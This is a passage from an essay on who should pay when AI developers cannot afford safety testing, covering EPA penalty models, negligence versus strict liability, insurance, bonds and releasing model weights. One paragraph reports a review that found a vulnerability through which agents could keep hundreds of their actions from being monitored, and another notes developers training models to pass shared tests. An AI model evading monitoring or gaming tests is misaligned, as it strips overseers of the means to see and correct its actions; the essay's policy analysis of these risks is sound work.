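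ABEL compares figures such as a company's debts, assets and cash flow, then uses the company's past results to project how much cash it could spare over the next few years. EPA prefers tax returns because they are complete and in a standard format. If a company refuses to provide its financial information, EPA tells its staff to seek the full penalty. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule, so that a developer that withheld its accounts could not claim a lack of money.

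INDIPAY would suit a claim made by an unpaid hobbyist. According to *INDIPAY+ Ability to Pay* (Freed and Gruszecka, 2018), it is a screening tool that looks at a person's cash flow and capacity to borrow, and it assumes a single payment. It could therefore underestimate what somebody could pay in instalments.

These models would work badly for AI startups. ABEL projects future finances from past earnings, so a startup that had earned nothing would look poor on its tax returns even if it had just raised $20 million from investors. The regulator would need to know how much cash the startup had when it planned its testing, how much more it could have raised, and whether a parent company was backing it financially. EPA has a separate tool that compares part of the current year with the same months in earlier years, which might help when a startup's finances have changed quickly.

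A firm that proves it cannot pay has still broken the law. EPA puts the burden of proof on the violator, and it allows a settlement based on inability to pay only if two conditions are met. Taking away the violator's gain must threaten to cause a bankruptcy, a plant closure or another extreme burden, and there must be an important public interest in keeping the firm in business. The startup might easily meet the first condition but would find the second harder, because the public does not need most startups to stay in business.

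### What the developer gained by not testing

BEN estimates how much better off a company is because it spent money late or never spent it. Suppose the company should have run the $2 million campaign and never did. If it pays a penalty two years later and money earns 10% a year, its gain, ignoring tax, is

$2 million × 1.1² = $2.42 million

If it ran the campaign six months late instead, it gained only half a year's return on $2 million, worth about $93,000 at the original date. That gain is a poor measure of how serious the delay was, because a test that comes after the harm may be useless to the victims.

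BEN has a larger gap when a developer skips a test to save time. NEWMOA's *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), a set of training slides from an association of state waste officials, explains that the model leaves out wrongful profits. If the company made an extra $4 million by launching a month early, BEN would count the $2 million it saved on the testing campaign but not the $4 million. An AI regulator would have to estimate that profit separately.

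Still, a regulator could borrow an idea from BEN to discourage developers from exaggerating the price of a test. If a developer claims that the campaign would have cost $8 million, the regulator can treat that figure as the developer's saving when it sets the penalty. Exaggerating the price would then increase the penalty the developer risks if its defence fails.

The method also takes time to get right. EPA asked for public comments on BEN in 1996 and again in 1999, and did not announce the resulting changes until 2005.

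### Help with costs for small firms

A regulator that believes a small firm's claim can help the firm pay without lowering the standard of evidence. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged about $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year to review a new drug application with clinical data. A company with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. Small medical device makers can also get reduced fees. Both kinds of company must provide the same quality of evidence as large ones.

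Fee relief covers the review but not the testing. The physician's essay puts the cost of one late-stage drug trial at about $20 million, and companies run nearly three on average for each drug. Waiving the fee for an AI safety review would do little for a startup that couldn't afford the tests. Free computing, or tests run by a government laboratory, would help more.

### "An interpretability audit was impossible"

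A regulator should first ask who was unable to do the audit. A startup that rents its model over the internet may be unable to audit it, but the startup should have a record of asking the model's developer for audit results. If the startup adapted an open model instead, the regulator can check whether ready-made auditing tools existed for that model.

Tools for reading activations have developed quickly, so the regulator should also ask which methods researchers had published when the developer finished its test plan, and whether the developer could have got them working before release.

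A developer that says testing was not feasible often means that an audit would have been too unreliable to be worthwhile. It then has to produce different evidence, such as results showing that the available method missed most planted faults in similar models or wrongly flagged too many sound ones. The regulator should also check the developer's behavioural test results for warnings that should have led the developer to investigate further or limit the release.

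A developer could get around this step by building its product so that nobody can inspect the model's activations, for example by choosing a supplier that forbids inspection. If the product is dangerous enough to need an audit, the regulator can treat the choice of supplier as part of the developer's decision to skip the audit.

### Hindsight and secrecy

After an accident, investigators who know that a model gave fatal advice in Welsh will easily conclude that someone should have tested it in Welsh. To reduce this hindsight bias, the regulator could show independent engineers the developer's records up to the release date, without saying what went wrong, and ask which tests they would have added. If none of them suggests testing in Welsh, the developer has a good defence. This method fails when the accident is so well known that the engineers recognise the case. The regulator could also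 check some models that have harmed nobody, to get a better idea of what careful developers usually do.

Developers may object that the records contain trade secrets, and some do. Publishing a description of how to get past a model's safeguards could also be dangerous. But outsiders can inspect private systems without publishing everything they see. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A regulator would need the power to return and verify such fixes.

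### The regulator's own resources

A regulator may have even less computing power than the startup. Hugging Face warns that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists are now limited more by money than by technical ability when they evaluate frontier agents. A company that knows this could demand that the regulator rerun an expensive test before rejecting its claim.

Most of the procedure, such as reading messages, getting quotes and checking invoices, takes skilled people but little computing. The regulator needs to run tests only when the answer depends on them, and it could charge the cost to a large developer whose claim turns out to be false. Running a sample of the tests may also be enough. One $2 million campaign costs as much as 50 exercises the size of Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 one.

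Small developers worry that an inquiry into feasibility will cost them more than the test. Lawyers and accountants could easily charge $50,000 to argue about a $10,000 review of test conversations. When a disputed test is that cheap and the model is not yet public, the regulator should skip the inquiry and tell the developer to run the test. It can save the full inquiry for expensive tests and dangerous models.

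### Shared tests and government evaluators

Much of the expense of testing comes from different people paying for the same work. Hugging Face describes a company, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist who run overlapping tests on overlapping models and each publish little more than a score. If they shared their full results in a common format, others could spend their money on new tests. Hugging Face hosts a collection of such results and thinks that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the known ways of shortening benchmarks.

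Sharing the cost of designing tests could make testing affordable for the startup. Suppose $1.8 million of the $2 million campaign is for designing the tests and $200,000 is for running them. If ten startups split the design cost, each pays $180,000 plus $200,000 to test its own model, a total of $380,000 instead of $2 million. A regulator could ask a developer that says it can't afford testing whether it tried to join such a group.

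Developers may train their models to pass shared tests, so the organisers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. All ten startups could also miss the same fault, and the tests would not cover what is unusual about a particular product.

A government evaluator such as Britain's AISI could run the tests for developers that cannot. It would have to choose which models to test first, and a long queue would give developers a new reason to say that testing took too long. A startup facing a six-month wait could reasonably ask to begin with a small, closely watched release, but being in the queue should not count as permission for a full release.

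A clean result from a government laboratory should not end the developer's responsibility, since the laboratory will have tested only some of the model's uses. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei similarly argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability if they fail to take reasonable care.

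## Who should bear the loss when adequate testing was out of reach

Suppose the developer in the invented case skips the $8 million campaign, which would have prevented only $5 million of expected harm, and the model then proves to have the fault and causes $1 billion of harm. Under the Hand formula the developer was not careless, and its position is stronger still if no test could have found the fault. Unless the law shifts the loss to someone else, the victims will bear it, including people who never used the model.

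A defendant can be free of blame and still have to pay. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage, because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. An AI developer could reply that the crew deliberately used somebody else's property, whereas the developer only took a 1% risk. That difference is real, so making developers pay for reasonable risks needs a further argument.

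### Risks that careful developers pass on to others

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that negligence law lets people who take reasonable care pass the remaining risk on to others. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Drivers therefore make some trips that they would not make if they had to pay for every injury they caused.

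The same applies to releasing a model. If the campaign costs $8 million, the Hand formula does not require it, and the full $10 million of expected harm remains. Suppose the release is worth $6 million to the developer and its customers. Under negligence, the developer goes ahead because the harm falls on other people, and society is $4 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would hold the model back because it would have to pay for the harm. If the release were worth $12 million, the developer would go ahead under either rule but would compensate the victims only under strict liability.

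A court could find that the release itself was negligent. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that this is unlikely, because courts usually judge how someone carried out an activity, not whether they should have done it at all. A developer that had done the standard red-teaming and evaluations would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

Negligence also gives people little reason to choose a safer way of doing the same thing. Weil points out that the driver of a large SUV has to take much the same precautions as the driver of a small car, although the SUV is more likely to kill a pedestrian. Similarly, a company might be able to do a job with either a specialised model or a much more capable general one. If, after careful testing, the specialised model still carries $500,000 of expected harm and the general one $5 million, negligence gives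 the company no reason to consider the difference when choosing between them.

Courts' mistakes add to the problem. In another of Weil's examples, a $900 precaution would remove a 1% risk of a $100,000 injury. It is worth taking, because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm. But a self-interested person will take it only if a court is more than 90% likely to hold him liable for leaving it out. (Small errors can have the opposite effect, because people take excessive care to make sure they are on the right side of the line.)

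American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI the same way. The developer would then pay for the foreseeable harms that made the activity dangerous, whatever tests it had run. No court appears to have extended this doctrine to AI yet.

Weil would keep the negligence standard for harm to people who chose to deal with the party that harmed them, since the price or the contract can reflect the risk. That makes sense for a bank that negotiates with an AI company, but it is less convincing for a teenager who uses a chatbot and knows nothing about its faults. When the victim is a stranger, Weil would also consider how the victim's own conduct contributed to the risk.

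### Replies to strict liability

The commentator Dean Ball, who proposed certifying AI developers in return for protection from lawsuits, worries that liability could stop innovation. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media all had some legal protection. These examples don't show that the technologies would have failed without it, since legislators may have protected them because they were already promising. Weil answers that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the developer's liability. Liability will hold back a release only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want caution.

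This answer assumes that the developer can collect the benefits, but the university lab gives its model away. On the earlier figures, releasing that model untested would do $2 million more good than harm. But under strict liability the lab would face $10 million of expected payments with no income to cover them, so it would not release the model. A grant for the $2 million test would be a better remedy than an exemption from liability, because it would also reduce the harm. Weil accepts that liability has a similar limit, since safety research benefits everyone and developers will do too little of it without prizes or subsidies.

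Some companies, by contrast, collect more from a release than the public gains. If a company earns $15 million from a release and $12 million of that is business taken from a rival with an equally good product, the public gains far less than the company does. Even strict liability may not stop such a company from releasing a model that does more harm than good.

Another objection is that users cause much of the harm. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the criminal is the obvious person to pay, but victims often cannot find him or get money from him. Ball would have developers and business customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps negotiated by AI systems, with better terms for a florist than for a hospital. In exchange, the developer would be protected from tort claims. The contracts could provide compensation for outsiders, but they would have no part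 in the negotiations.

The nuclear industry has a narrower rule. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Applied to AI, this rule would make a developer with careless safeguards liable. It would not help the victims of a developer whose safeguards were as good as anyone could make them, and strict liability is meant to protect those victims.

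Losses too large for any company or insurer to pay are the hardest to deal with. Weil proposes *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's actual loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe. These could account for harm up to 1,000 times what is insurable if there were 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times what is insurable if there were ten. The court would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, and the first award might bankrupt a small developer. Ball, too, thinks that liability alone is a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

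### The incentive to find out

A rule about who pays also affects how hard developers look for faults. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed this problem for people who do not know how dangerous their activity is. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, summarise his result that strict liability leads such people to acquire the right amount of information, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

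The invented case shows why. Suppose the developer can run only one testing campaign, has enough money to pay any damages, and faces victims who can prove causation. The table gives the developer's expected cost, including the price of the test.

| Rule | Run the $2 million test | Skip it | Run the $8 million test | Skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $7 million | $10 million | $13 million | $10 million |
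| Negligence, if the court judges only the response to known faults | $2 million | Nothing | $8 million | Nothing |
| Negligence, if the court also judges the decision not to test | $2 million | $10 million | $8 million | Nothing |

Under strict liability, a developer will run a $2 million test that saves it $5 million in expected damages. It will skip an $8 million test that costs more than the damages it would prevent, which is also what society would want. Nobody has to tell the developer which tests are reasonable, because it gains from any test that saves more than it costs.

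If a court looks only at how a developer dealt with faults it knew about, the developer does best by not finding out about them. This changes if the court also asks whether the developer should have tested for them, but the court then has to know that a test existed, what it cost and how well it worked. A developer might even avoid exploring a promising new test, because its notes could later prove that the test was possible.

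The last row also depends on the victims being able to prove causation. If they could not, the developer's cost of skipping the $2 million test would fall from $10 million to nothing. A court could also cause waste by requiring too much testing. If the developer expected a court to wrongly find the $8 million test reasonable, it would spend $8 million to avoid $10 million of liability, although the test prevents only $5 million of harm.

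Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make a cautious developer prefer not to learn about its risks, even under strict liability. In the earlier example, a model has a 90% chance of being a fairly safe type and a 10% chance of being a risky one. With no further testing, insurance for the full $1 billion would cost $10 million. If a pilot study first revealed the type, the developer would pay $1 million for a safe model or $53.5 million for a risky one, including the $8 million campaign. The average would fall to $6.25 million before the cost of the pilot, but some developers would rather pay a certain $10 million than take a 10% chance of paying $53.5 million. An insurer could solve this by requiring the pilot and agreeing the price before anyone knew the result.

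### Developers with too little to lose

In the table, strict liability works well because the developer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when the liable party can't. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose. He may therefore take too little care, and may take up dangerous activities he would avoid if he had to pay in full.

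The startup can lose only its $1.5 million, so its expected liability is $15,000, and the testing campaign would halve that. The threat of damages therefore gives the startup a reason to spend up to $7,500 on a test that would prevent $5 million of harm. The $10 billion company, if it can pay the whole loss, has a reason to spend up to $5 million. So the developers most likely to say that they could not afford a test are also those that liability deters least. (The startup's founders may still want to test for other reasons, such as their reputation or their conscience.)

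According to Shavell, the problem is less severe under negligence, because someone who takes proper care escapes liability. Under strict liability, the $2 million campaign halves a developer's expected payments, so it saves any firm worth less than $1 billion 0.5% of its assets and pays for itself only if the firm has at least $400 million. Under negligence, if the court judges the decision to test and the victims can prove causation, the same campaign saves 1% of the firm's assets and pays for itself at $200 million. A firm with $300 million would therefore run the test only under negligence, and the startup would not run it under either rule.

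### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require developers to buy liability insurance before releasing a model. Few poor developers would buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear.

If insurers set premiums equal to the expected harm, $1 billion of cover would cost $10 million for the untested model and $5 million for the tested one. Testing would save the developer $3 million after the cost of the campaign. But the startup could afford neither premium, so unless it found more money, a requirement for full cover would amount to a ban.

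Partial cover is cheaper but has less effect. The startup could buy $100 million of cover for $1 million, which would give it more reason to consider whether the model was worth releasing. But the campaign would reduce that premium by only $500,000, so the startup would still have no financial reason to spend $2 million on it.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that the effect of these rules depends heavily on what insurers can observe. Compulsory insurance tends to increase care if insurers can check a developer's precautions and adjust the premium. Otherwise it can reduce care, because a fully insured developer pays the same whether or not it tests. Insurers can check that a developer ran a testing campaign, but they have much more difficulty telling whether it covered the right situations.

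The insurance market does not look ready for a requirement of this size. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general business policies, although some specialist cover is available. Anthropic's reported warning to investors suggests that even the largest developers could not insure against the worst losses. Weil adds that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a model was likely to cause before setting the required cover, and that insurers need better evaluations to price that cover. A small developer might therefore need good tests to get the insurance required to release its model.

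### Capital, bonds and funds

A *minimum capital* rule would let only developers with a certain amount of assets release dangerous models. It would keep out the startup, which has too little at stake, but also some developers whose models do more good than harm. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 and possible losses of several million. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay for the expected harm. In Shavell's 2005 model, the best requirement is always lower than the full possible loss. Unlike insurance with adjustable premiums, a capital rule gives the developers it admits no new reason to be careful.

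Under a *bond* requirement, the developer would set money aside before release and recover it later if there had been no harm. This would stop an owner from moving assets out of a company before victims could claim them. But it would not give a poor developer more money, and tying up $100 million for a year at 6% interest would cost $6 million, three times the price of the cheaper testing campaign. If another company guaranteed the bond instead, that company would have a reason to check the developer's tests.

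The law could also make investors or a parent company pay. Shavell thinks this can reduce risk if those parties have enough assets and some control over the developer. It would work well against a large company that put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with $1.5 million, but would be harder to justify against someone who owned 1% of a startup and had no say in the release.

A compensation fund would help victims most. If 100 developers each paid in $10 million, it could cover the whole $1 billion, even if the developer whose model caused the harm was bankrupt or blameless. But a flat charge would give developers no reason to test, so the fund would need to charge less for well-tested models. Taxpayers could reasonably pay the contribution for a model that a university gives away, since the public benefits.

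American nuclear law combines compulsory insurance with a shared fund and limits the industry's total liability. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that the limit does not reduce the risk itself, and that a disaster could cost more than the available money. Ball suggests a similar collective scheme for catastrophic AI risks once people understand them better. Weil objects that a limit on liability suits a system meant mainly to compensate victims, while the main purpose of AI liability should be to prevent disasters.

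Direct rules on testing are still needed alongside these measures. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better, because some injurers cannot pay and regulators do not know enough to set perfect rules. A regulator could require the cheap tests that are clearly worthwhile for every developer, and rely on liability to encourage richer developers to find others.

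### Whether a developer that cannot test should release

The simplest rule is that a developer that cannot pay for adequate testing should not release its model. This would protect strangers before anyone was hurt, even from a startup that the threat of damages would not deter. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate. If adequate testing had to rule out every serious fault, no developer could release anything. A more sensible duty would require developers to run the tests that are worth their price, or to take some other measure that protects people equally well.

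On that definition, the startup should not release its model to everybody without running the $2 million campaign. The developer that skipped the $8 million campaign may go ahead, but there is still a good case for making it pay for the harm. When no useful test exists, Weil thinks the responsible course may be to wait until safeguards improve, even for a developer that has followed every known best practice. The argument for waiting is most persuasive when the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who gain nothing from the model.

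The university lab is a harder case. If nobody will pay for the $2 million campaign, an absolute duty not to release the untested model would cost the public its $2 million net benefit. But the lab could keep the model on its own servers and switch it off if a fault appeared. If the $1 billion of harm would build up evenly over a year and the fault became obvious after a month, switching it off then would cut the expected harm from $10 million to about $830,000.

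The lab loses this protection if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, because anyone can then use them to run a copy. Suppose the lab announces the fault after one month, and half of all use then stops. The other half continues for the remaining 11 months, bringing the total harm to about $542 million and the expected harm to $5.4 million. People who want to misuse the model are the least likely to delete their copies. The lab can still publish the weights later if the model proves safe on its servers, but it cannot undo publishing them now.

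There are still good reasons to publish weights. Other researchers can study the model, small developers can build on it, and the lab doesn't have to run it on its own servers, which could cost more than the test if the model is popular. The danger depends on what the release adds to the models people can already download. If an equally capable model with similar weaknesses is already available, one more may make little difference, and a strict duty to withhold it would protect almost nobody.

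A lab whose model has a new and dangerous ability cannot make that argument. If it can't afford to test the model or host it safely, it should keep the weights private until someone else pays for testing or safe hosting. Strict liability would not be an adequate substitute, because the lab could not pay for a $1 billion disaster or take back copies of the weights once the disaster had begun.
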